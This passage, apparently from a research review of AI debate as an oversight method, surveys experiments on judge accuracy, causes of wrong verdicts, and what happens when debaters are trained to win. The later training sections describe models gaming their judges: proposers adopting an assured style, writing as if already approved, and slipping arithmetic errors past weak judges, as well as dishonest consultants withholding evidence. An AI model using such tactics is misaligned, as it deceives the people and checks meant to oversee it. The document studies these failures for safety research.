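|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The top row shows accuracy without debate. The model judge scored 48%, which is at chance, so it evidently wasn't recalling the stories. People scored 60%, perhaps because the wording of the answers hinted at the correct one. The model judge scored 92.5% when given the story, so debate closed much, but not all, of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it.

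Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* shows why a judge's accuracy should be compared with that of a judge that hasn't read the debate. A judge based on Claude 2 was right 73% of the time after reading the debaters' arguments. Guessing would score 50%, but a judge that saw only the question and answers scored 67%. After training, the judge that read the arguments reached 78%, while the other stayed at 67%.

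To study persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters from four models by varying the number of drafts and sometimes adding a round of criticism and revision. They ranked the debaters in a tournament by how often each convinced the judge, regardless of which answer was true. Then each debater argued against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. The judge reached the right verdict more often when the debaters ranked higher. In consultancy, however, the judge was less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

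The reason seems to be that selecting for persuasiveness improved arguments for the right answer more than arguments for the wrong one. This is encouraging because the selection used only the judge's preferences, not the answer key. But Khan and colleagues call the result weak evidence about what perfect debaters would do. Picking the best of 16 drafts can't produce an argument the model would never have written. The models had also been trained to be honest, and they often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, despite instructions not to. A model that had learned to deceive might benefit more from the same selection.

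Longer debates didn't help the model judges. GPT-4-Turbo was about as accurate after one or two rounds as after six, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo got noticeably worse after the second round.

### Why the judges went wrong

Both teams read the debates that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes. One verdict can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of a wrong verdict in debate | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
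|---|---|---|
| Honest debater left out or chose poorly among the evidence | 46% | 67% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or piece of evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Honest debater didn't properly answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | Not possible |
| Right answer hard to show with quotations | Not recorded | 26% |
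| Right answer only implied by the story | 4% | 14% |
| Debate hard to follow | 4% | 9% |

The percentages for Michael and colleagues come from only about two dozen debates, so each wrong verdict accounts for about four percentage points. Still, the leading cause is the same in both studies. Khan and colleagues write that the story often contained a line that clearly proved the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim, but the honest debater failed to use it. In consultancy, judges erred mainly because they couldn't get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which contributed to 52% of the errors in the first study and 74% in the second.

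Judges can also respond to things other than evidence, such as rhetorical style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 participants judged debates about detective stories, and style moved their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

Neither team lists obfuscated arguments as a cause. Michael and colleagues say that obfuscated arguments weren't a significant problem in these debates. They point out that Barnes and Christiano chose tricky questions to find the limits of debate, and that Barnes and Christiano's debaters had no text to quote from. Khan and colleagues' nearest categories are debates that were hard to follow and answers that were hard to show with quotations, but a debate can have either problem without containing a flaw that nobody can find.

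For the most common error, the researchers could reread the story and point to the line that the honest debater should have used. This makes the error quite unlike an obfuscated argument, in which the honest debater can't find such a line.

When Khan and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The pooled verdict was therefore wrong on only one or two of the 47 questions. An argument with a flaw that judges cannot find should mislead most of them the same way, so pooling would do little to correct it. Most of the errors here look more like slips by individual judges, or the result of differences between debates on the same question.

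Michael and colleagues note that the dishonest debaters may not have found the best ways to win. They say they can't rule this out from the transcripts, because they would have to invent a better dishonest strategy and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

### Why one quotation is often enough

Michael and colleagues print several debates in full, including one about why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy story "The Cool War", sells small arms to two Cubans. The right answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

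The dishonest debater quotes what Pashkov tells the Cubans during the sale, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the opening statements, the judge gives the right answer a 30% chance. The honest debater argues that Pashkov later turns on the Cubans, and the judge raises the probability to 60% but asks how he frames them. The honest debater then quotes one line in which Pashkov takes an invoice he got from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car, and another in which an official reports finding it. The judge raises the probability to 99% and ends the debate.

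In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer. The judge asked for contrary evidence, for the first and last 500 characters of the story, and for Pashkov's own thoughts. The consultant supplied a lot of text but never mentioned the planted invoice. After a much longer exchange, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

In these debates, the disputed claims are about a short text, and both debaters can search all of it. If one makes a false claim about the plot, the other can usually find a sentence that contradicts it. This even works for claims that something never happens. In one of the two-turn debates run by Parrish and colleagues, the wrong answer involved bounty hunters, and the honest writer replied that the story never mentions any. Although no quotation could prove this, a single one could have disproved it, and the opponent had none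 to offer. In Barnes and Christiano's factoring example, by contrast, no such search is practical.

Human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, about one long paragraph, even though the researchers had excluded questions that annotators said could be answered from a sentence or two.

### Questions that no quotation settles

Parrish and colleagues examined the arguments from their two-turn study and found that when one answer was plainly false, the honest writer could build a case around a few key passages and had a strong advantage. The two sides looked much more evenly matched on questions that called for interpretation, such as one about the story's mood.

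A debater who argues that a story is hopeful can quote three hopeful lines, and the opponent can quote three bleak ones. All six quotes are genuine, and none contradicts another. To decide who is right, the judge needs to know which lines are typical of the story, which requires something close to reading it.

Questions about motive can be just as hard. Characters lie, and many stories never state why someone acts. Pashkov's remark about disturbances was a real quotation but a poor guide to his intentions. The judge reached the right verdict because Pashkov's later actions revealed those intentions. If the story had left out the invoice, both readings might have remained plausible. Questions about how a character changes, or what the events mean as a whole, also depend on many passages.

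Questions like these are a better test of whether debate can handle evidence too large to show the judge, but they tend to have less reliable answer keys. Some of Parrish and colleagues' raters thought the interpretive questions were truly debatable. Michael and colleagues used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, as did Khan and colleagues. This makes the answer key more reliable but probably also removes many questions of interpretation. The remaining questions will tend to be about facts that a careful reader can point to.

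Michael and colleagues raise the related concern that experts may be unable to justify some of their knowledge with a few pieces of evidence, because it comes from seeing thousands of examples, as with a feel for a language or a specialist's hunch. Debates over a hidden 5,000-word story can't show how well debate works for that kind of knowledge.

### What a hidden-passage error rate measures

When the judge cannot read the passage, the error rate mostly measures how often the honest debater fails to find or present the right evidence, and how often the judge overlooks it. Both failures matter for real uses of debate, especially when the answer is buried in a large body of documents. But the rate is weak evidence of how often debate fails when everyone has the evidence and nobody can find the mistake in an argument.

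Researchers can check whether an experiment measures only retrieval by showing some judges the quotations without the arguments. Khan and colleagues tried this with their model judge, which was considerably more accurate with the quotations alone than with both. The arguments had helped the dishonest side more. Judges in both studies by Parrish and colleagues also did better with quotations alone, though only slightly. The opponent still matters in such a test, because a dishonest consultant wouldn't have supplied the other side's quotations. But if judges do as well without the arguments, the error rate doesn't measure whether they can tell good reasoning from bad.

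Someone who has read the story can also check each wrong verdict by looking for a passage that would have settled the debate. The experimenter can then count the debates that had such a passage separately from those that didn't. The second group needs a closer look, since it may include bad questions as well as arguments that were hard to answer. Sorting the questions this way before the debates, and reporting an error rate for each group, is better because the verdicts can't influence the sorting.

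A more direct test is to rerun the debates that the honest debater lost, this time giving it the best passage in the story. If the judge now gets nearly all of them right, the earlier errors came from the debater's failure to find that passage. If the judge is still wrong, the cause is either how the judge weighs arguments or a question that the story doesn't settle.

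## Debates over science, logic, mathematics and code that the judge can read

Researchers create a capability gap, rather than an information gap, by showing the debaters and the judge the same question and using a weaker model, or a person who doesn't know the subject, as the judge.

A judge who can read the question can also try to answer it, and may do quite well, so the judge's error rate without a debate matters even more here than in debates about a story the judge can't read.

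### Who picks the answers, and how many

When the experimenter assigns the sides, the wrong answer comes from the question writer or a random draw, and the debater defending it usually doesn't believe it.

Alternatively, the debater can choose which answer to defend. Its wrong answers are then real mistakes, which are probably harder for a judge to catch. Kenton and colleagues found that consultants misled judges more often with wrong answers they had chosen than with ones they had been given. They suspect this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average.

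If the debate is about one proposed answer, the experimenter must also decide whether the critic has to oppose it. Kenton and colleagues always supplied an opponent. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree, so it didn't have to invent objections to right answers. But when the critic agrees with a wrong answer, nobody argues against it.

For the judge-alone baseline, the judge can either answer the question from scratch or see the proposed answer, without any argument for it, and decide whether it is right. The second is the fairer comparison for debates about one answer, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

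### Nine tasks in 2024

Kenton and colleagues ran debates on 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides for three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, all much weaker than current models.

| Task | The two answers concern | Hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | A long story or article | The text |
| BoolQ | A Wikipedia article | The article |
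| GPQA with explanations | Graduate-level science | An expert's explanation of the answer |
| GPQA | The same science questions | Nothing |
| MMLU | School and college subjects | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Popular misconceptions | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Two chains of logic, one with "is" and "is not" swapped | Nothing |
| GSM8KQA | Two Python programs for a school mathematics problem, one of which gives the wrong result | Nothing |
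| MMMU | College questions with images | Nothing |

When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, debate made every judge except Gemma 7B more accurate than it was alone. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as strong as the debaters. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference.

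Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges because they were weaker than the debaters, but not hopelessly weak. They conclude from these two judges that debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. They calculated significance for the five tasks together, not separately for GPQA and school mathematics.

Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the sides, though Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a low bar. When the strong model chose its own answer, it was right on 84% of the questions in the five text tasks. A judge who heard only a consultant was about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. With an opponent present, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones.

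Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had been wrong. Twelve were PrOntoQA debates, and in 11 of these the judge itself had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to act on it, which is nearly the opposite of what happens with an obfuscated argument. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, and in half of them the dishonest debater had interpreted an ambiguous question in a way that suited its case.

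They suggest the judges may have been poorly prepared, since developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge debates. Asking the judges to reason step by step before the verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate.

### Five pairings on code and logic puzzles

By 2026 much stronger models were available, and Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of debater and judge on programming problems from CodeContests+ and logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Two copies of the stronger model served as proposer and critic, and neither could change sides. After both had given two rounds of speeches, the weaker model gave its verdict.

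They scored judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to verdicts on right and wrong answers. The table lists the gain, in hundredths of that score, over open consultancy, where the stronger model defends its own solution unopposed. The last column, based on a review of the judges' written reasoning, gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own. The consultancy figure comes first, then the debate figure.

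| Debaters | Judge | Questions | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

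In the three pairings that debate improved, it cut false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left false rejections about the same. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail or an example grid that didn't fit the proposed rule.

The fall of 7.3 to 10.0 points appears to be a share of all debates, most of which were about right answers, so it is much larger as a share of wrong answers. For the first pairing, Elasky and colleagues report in their post that the proposer solved 73.7% of the problems, and that the judge accepted 86.4% of the solutions after consultancy and 79.0% after debate. Together with the macro-F1 scores, these figures imply that the judge accepted about 62% of the wrong solutions after consultancy and about 33% after debate. It rejected about 5% of the right ones in both conditions, so the overall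 error rate fell from about 20% to about 12%.

Debate can help by making the judge less sceptical. When Claude Opus 4.5, as judge, saw only the proposed answer, it tended to reject right ones. Adding the critic's opening statement raised the share of right answers it accepted by 33 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers it accepted by 8.5 points.

Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues tested a shorter debate in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first statement. In the three pairings that gained from debate, the judge's verdicts matched those of the full debate 94–99% of the time. This result applies only to models without debate training, and later speeches might still be useful in training.

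They also used the programming problems to test whether the benefit came from the extra computation rather than from the critic, by giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one. Adding the second consultant made no significant difference for Qwen3.5-35B and made Qwen3-4B significantly worse.

### What the critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone. The judge must also check what the critic says, not just summarise it.

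In all five pairings, the debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. It solved 60–74% of the questions alone but classified 76–91% of the solutions correctly. This advantage didn't predict where debate would help, because in two pairings the judge was already about as good at checking as the critic. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.

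On the second part, the last column of the table shows that gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in only 31% of its correct verdicts once a critic was present, down from 82% without one. It reported the critic's disagreement as testimony instead.

The condition fits the data, but there are only five pairings, and both parts of the condition failed in the same two. The pairings that gained were also the most capable ones. Elasky and colleagues therefore treat the condition as a hypothesis. Researchers can test it with little effort before running a full experiment by having the critic and the judge separately classify a sample of solutions with known answers, and by reading some of the judge's reasoning.

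The evidence on checking is also mixed, and the judge may write out a check and still reach the critic's conclusion. In the pairings that gained, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. In the later post, Elasky and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop would happen anyway because critics make more mistakes on hard questions. But the researchers say the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to verify.

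If so, the judge's error rate in these debates is largely the critic's error rate. The critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers. In those debates, both debaters were sincerely mistaken, unlike the debaters in an obfuscated argument. Using one model family for all three roles may make shared mistakes more common.

A commenter on the post objected that the set-up "doesn't sound like adversarial debate" and amounts to a grader with some help. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it isn't adversarial and said they hope to train models on both this version and the strictly competitive one. Their results so far show how much an honest second opinion helps a weaker judge, but not what happens when the critic or the proposer tries to mislead.

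### How the judge and its instructions change the gain

Elasky and colleagues tested how much the gain depends on the judge by replacing the judge while keeping the finished transcripts from the first pairing. They also tried a simpler judge prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, work through an example itself, and demand a specific failing input before calling a program wrong.

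| Judge and prompt | Consultancy score | Debate score | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 (not significant) |

The debate score barely changed. Debate's gain over consultancy shrank because the judge did better in consultancy, and with the stronger judge and simpler prompt the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero. Elasky and colleagues consider +7.3 the more dependable estimate for the original pairing, because the long prompt had made the smaller judge do worse in consultancy.

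The simpler prompt isn't better for every judge. It lowered gpt-oss-20B's debate score by 5.5 points, partly because the model more often gave its verdict in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Anyone who reuses a published error rate therefore needs to know which model was the judge and which prompt it was given.

### Mathematics, added later

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three sets of olympiad-style mathematics problems. The table gives macro-F1 scores for three pairings on about 740 problems.

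| Debaters and judge | Full debate | Critic's opening only | Consultancy | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

The first two pairings did significantly better in debate than in consultancy, bringing the number of gains to five of eight. Only the first pairing beat a judge who saw the answer with no argument (last column). The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 on answers alone, 0.682 after hearing a consultant, and 0.746 in debate, so adding a critic mostly reversed the drop caused by the consultant. The researchers read transcripts and found that full consultancy made judges agree with wrong answers much more often.

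With the gpt-oss pairing, debate had shown no gain over consultancy on programming problems, so whether debate helps depends on the questions as well as the models. The mathematics scores are less reliable than the others because they depend on matching final answers.

### People as judges of scientific claims

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used both people and models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement is that the supercomputer Frontier became the first public exascale computer in 2022, and the false one is that it became the first public petascale computer. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, each defending one of the two statements. Each person chose a statement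 before reading the debate and again afterwards.

Five experiments involved 507 people in total. The main result comes from only one of them, in which the number of people who answered correctly rose from 38 of 92 (41.3%) to 53 of 92 (57.6%, p = 0.028). In a separate consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

The improvement is encouraging, but people were still wrong 42% of the time after reading both sides. With 92 people, 57.6% accuracy is hard to distinguish from coin-flipping. The debate group also happened to start 10 points behind the consultancy group, and if many of the first answers were guesses, some of the rise could be a return towards 50%. After the debate and the consultancy, the two groups were about 9 points apart.

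Combining verdicts didn't fix this. When Carro and colleagues let small groups vote, with more weight for confident members, accuracy was 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other people didn't improve accuracy either. In the hidden-story debates of Khan and colleagues, pooling many verdicts removed most of the errors, which suggests that judges share more of the same mistakes about these scientific claims. The comparison is rough, though, because Carro and colleagues used much smaller groups. Some of the errors may come from the answer key, since Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from published sources and no specialist checked them.

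Debate had mixed effects on model judges given the same pairs of statements. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models probably knew the facts from their training data, so debate had few errors to correct and could easily mislead judges who were already right. Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to start from a false belief about the subject, which lowered average accuracy to about 50%. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

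*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on subjects about which people already have firm opinions. It used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Half of the human judges held mainstream views and half were sceptics, who believed for example that vaccines and masks don't work. GPT-4o debaters argued over whether each claim was true, and judges could ask questions. The debaters could cite web sources that the judges couldn't open, so part of their advantage over the judges was access to information.

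Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 15 points for people with mainstream views and about 5 points (not significant) for sceptics. When people started with the right answer, a consultant arguing for the wrong one changed their minds about half the time. The comparison somewhat favours debate, because Rahman and colleagues picked the 51 debate judges from the 68 who had already done consultancy, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully.

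They also ran debates on 184 claims about climate change, but only with model judges. Model judges reached the right verdict more often in debate than when a consultant argued for the wrong side, though GPT-4o's verdicts depended on whether the debater arguing for the correct side spoke first. About four in five of the climate claims were true, so a judge who called every claim true would be wrong only about 20% of the time.

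### Why the error rates are so far apart

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to vary one factor at a time. The researchers asked pairs of strong models to answer questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level collection covering 285 fields. They kept the 620 cases in which exactly one model was right and had each model defend its answer before a weak judge.

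When GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 debated GPQA questions, GPT-4o-mini as judge reached the wrong verdict 31% of the time, and Gemma-3-4B did so 53% of the time. When the same models debated questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o-mini's error rate rose to 67%. Some of that increase may come from mistakes in the exam's answer key.

Averaged over all pairings and tasks, judges were right 49.2% of the time after debate and 57.0% after reading two sets of arguments written independently. The better debater in each pair was right on about 65% of the questions, so a judge who always sided with it would have been right more often than judges were under either method. Jiang and colleagues got 62.1% by letting the models revise their answers and look for their real point of disagreement. However, they assume that the models are basically honest. Their judge nearly always accepted the answer the models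 agreed on, which gives little protection if the models are dishonest.

Their selection of questions explains part of the high error rate, because the judge never saw the cases that both models got right, which are usually easy. The judge also never saw the cases that both got wrong, which caused many of the errors in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

| Source | Debaters | Judge | Questions | Error rate without debate | Error rate after debate |
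|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 20% (consultancy) | 12% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Scientific claims | 15% | 10% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma-3-4B | Scientific claims | 28% | 53% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | People | Scientific claims | 59% | 42% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | People | COVID-19 claims | 37% | 30% |
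| Jiang and colleagues | GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 | GPT-4o-mini | GPQA | 77% | 31% |
| Jiang and colleagues | GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 | GPT-4o-mini | Humanity's Last Exam | 83% | 67% |

The rates without debate in the last two rows are high partly because the judge had to choose among all the options, not just the two that the debaters defended.

The judge's prior knowledge accounts for much of the spread. GPT-5.2 has a low error rate after debate mainly because its error rate was already low before. The size of the gap between the judge and the debaters also seems to matter. Kenton and colleagues found that debate harmed their weakest judge and the judge that matched the debaters, and Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern among their model judges. A judge may benefit only if it knows less than the debaters but is capable enough to learn from them. This reading is tentative because neither team varied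 the gap while holding everything else fixed, and the people in Carro's experiment don't obviously fit on the same scale as the models.

The share of wrong answers also matters. When debaters are assigned sides, every debate includes a wrong answer, whereas Qwen3.5-122B got only about a quarter of its programming problems wrong.

For these reasons, no single number describes the error rate of debate. A usable figure applies to one pairing of models. For example, Qwen3.5-122B acted as both proposer and critic on 976 programming problems, and solved 74% of them as proposer. Qwen3.5-35B, judging under a sceptical prompt, accepted about a third of the wrong solutions and rejected about one in twenty of the right ones. Neither model had been trained to win debates.

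## Measuring again after debaters are trained to win

Most of the error rates so far come from models that were prompted to debate but not trained to win. Elasky and colleagues explicitly exclude training from their experiments. But training is the main purpose of debate in the 2018 proposal, and it can change the error rate even if the judge stays the same.

A judge's false acceptance rate can change when the proposer is trained, because it is an average over the wrong answers the proposer writes. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of ordinary wrong answers but 95% of those written in a very assured style, and the proposer uses that style for 2% of its wrong answers. The measured rate is 21.5%. In reinforcement learning, the usual training method, the model attempts each question several times, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. If the judge's verdict is the reward, the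 assured style becomes more common. Once the proposer uses it for 90% of its wrong answers, the same judge accepts 87.5% of them.

Training can also lower the rate, since a critic may get better at exposing mistakes with practice. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger, so the experimenter has to save copies of the model during training, known as checkpoints, and test each one on questions with verified answers. The answer key must not be used in training. Otherwise the model learns partly from true answers, which won't be available for the questions people want debate for.

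### Training against a judge with no critic

Without a critic, the error rate can rise quickly. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. The model judged its own answers without seeing the answer key, then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted on 1,319 test problems had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The judge accepted 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%.

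Zhou also had the original, untrained model judge the later answers. Its false acceptance rate rose too, from 65% to 89% on a sample of 128 problems, so the answers had changed as well as the judge. When training rewarded answers that matched the answer key instead of answers the judge accepted, the rise disappeared.

Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by suppressing its reasoning, to leave plenty of room for error. If *a* is the proposer's accuracy, *f* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, the judge's pass rate is *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f*. The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy is therefore (1 − *a*)*f* − *ar*, which can't be more than 1 − *a*, the share of wrong answers. So when the proposer is accurate, the gap can be small even if the judge accepts many of the wrong answers. When Zhou let the model reason, it started at 84% accuracy and the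 gap after training was only about 9 percentage points, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

The later wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter and neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic, rather than obfuscated arguments. The judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute. This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem, and on programming questions it made the smallest judge slightly worse. Zhou describes debate as a separate mechanism, and these experiments don't test it.

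*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tracked false acceptances step by step on the same kind of problem, in 12 pairings of a small proposer with a judge that stayed fixed during training. The runs lasted at least 150 steps. In every pairing, the false acceptance rate typically rose three-tenths of the way from its starting value to 100% within the first 50 steps, and in some pairings within 15. Measuring only at the start and end of training would not show how early this rise happens.

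The choice of judge mattered a great deal. With the same half-billion-parameter proposer, three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ended up accepting very different shares of wrong answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% |

Wang used these runs to question whether the capability gap between proposer and judge determines how soon the judge is fooled. In two comparisons planned in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its proposer was fooled sooner. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and most of the judges were at least as large as the proposer, so the results are limited evidence about clearly weaker judges.

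In one case, Qwen2.5-7B accepted a wrong total for the pictures drawn by three people. Every step in the answer is correct except the last, which gives 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. Checking the addition would have exposed the error.

Wang also found that accuracy during training can overstate how much the proposer has improved. Accuracy on the training attempts rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. In the four that Wang checked, it rose mostly because the proposer's randomly sampled attempts had become more like its single most likely answer. The accuracy of that most likely answer hardly changed on problems kept out of training.

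One training run may not be enough either. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a different model, Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose well above its starting value in three of five runs. The five runs differed only in their random seeds.

### Early debate training on hidden stories

Training with an opponent had a better effect in a 2024 study. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Samuel Arnesen's team trained Llama 3 8B to debate hard QuALITY questions, with one copy defending the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the team had first trained on human verdicts and then kept unchanged.

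The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other checkpoints, compared with 31% for the starting version. On 433 questions kept for testing, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters. Training also made consultants more persuasive, but it did not make the judge more accurate. After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as much from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

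The judge gained little from the debaters' replies to each other. Across all checkpoints, it was right in 77% of debates and in 75% of cases where it read speeches by two consultants who hadn't seen each other's. So the training seems to have improved the debaters' evidence more than their refutations. The debaters also had little room to build an obfuscated argument, because each side had only two short speeches and there was a story to quote from. Arnesen's team say that stronger models might still find such arguments.

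They also tested with GPT-4o, a second judge not used in training. The debaters that did best with the first judge also did best with the second (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the first judge's particular weaknesses. Testing with a second judge is useful, but it can't replace an answer key. In Zhou's experiment, the trained model's wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families, and a panel that required three different models to agree still accepted more than half of those answers.

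### Debate training on mathematics

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used much stronger models and no hidden information. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The proposer began slightly below that accuracy and soon surpassed it.

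The judge voted eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward was the share of votes for its answer, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used half of the problems for training and the other half for testing. They used the answer key only for measurement, except in one comparison run where they rewarded the proposer for matching it.

| What the proposer's reward depended on | Peak accuracy on test problems |
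|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| Match with the true answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on unopposed verdicts and training on true answers. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They pooled four runs with a critic and three without, and had only one run with true answers.

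After the peak, the reward kept rising without a critic, but accuracy fell and the judge's agreement with the key, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, declined steadily. With a critic, agreement held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. This difference matters more than the two extra points, because someone training on questions without a key can't see the peak and stop there.

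Some of this stability may come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. A proposer trained this way takes longer to learn what fools the judge. Slower learning is probably not the whole explanation, because the debating proposer reached a higher accuracy and then kept it.

It is also hard to tell from win rates whether debaters have stopped improving, because if both sides improve together, each can keep winning at the same rate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues therefore matched the proposer from each checkpoint against critics from slightly earlier and later checkpoints. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and the proposer after about 40%. Measurements after the 40% mark describe debaters that had largely stopped learning but had not necessarily found the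 best possible arguments.

A correlation can stay steady while false acceptances rise and false rejections fall, or the reverse, so an estimate of the error rate needs both figures at each checkpoint.

### What the trained debaters did

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write as though a judge or an opponent had already approved its work, and did so in about 90% of answers by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

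The proposer didn't develop this habit when it faced a critic, though it still relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped. It also learned to quibble over the wording of the question, but this rarely won a majority of the votes.

All of this is cruder than an obfuscated argument. Such arguments had little chance to appear in the experiment, because the critic had at most 150 words and nobody had to break a disputed claim into smaller ones. The researchers say they don't fully understand which misleading behaviours debate prevented, or why.

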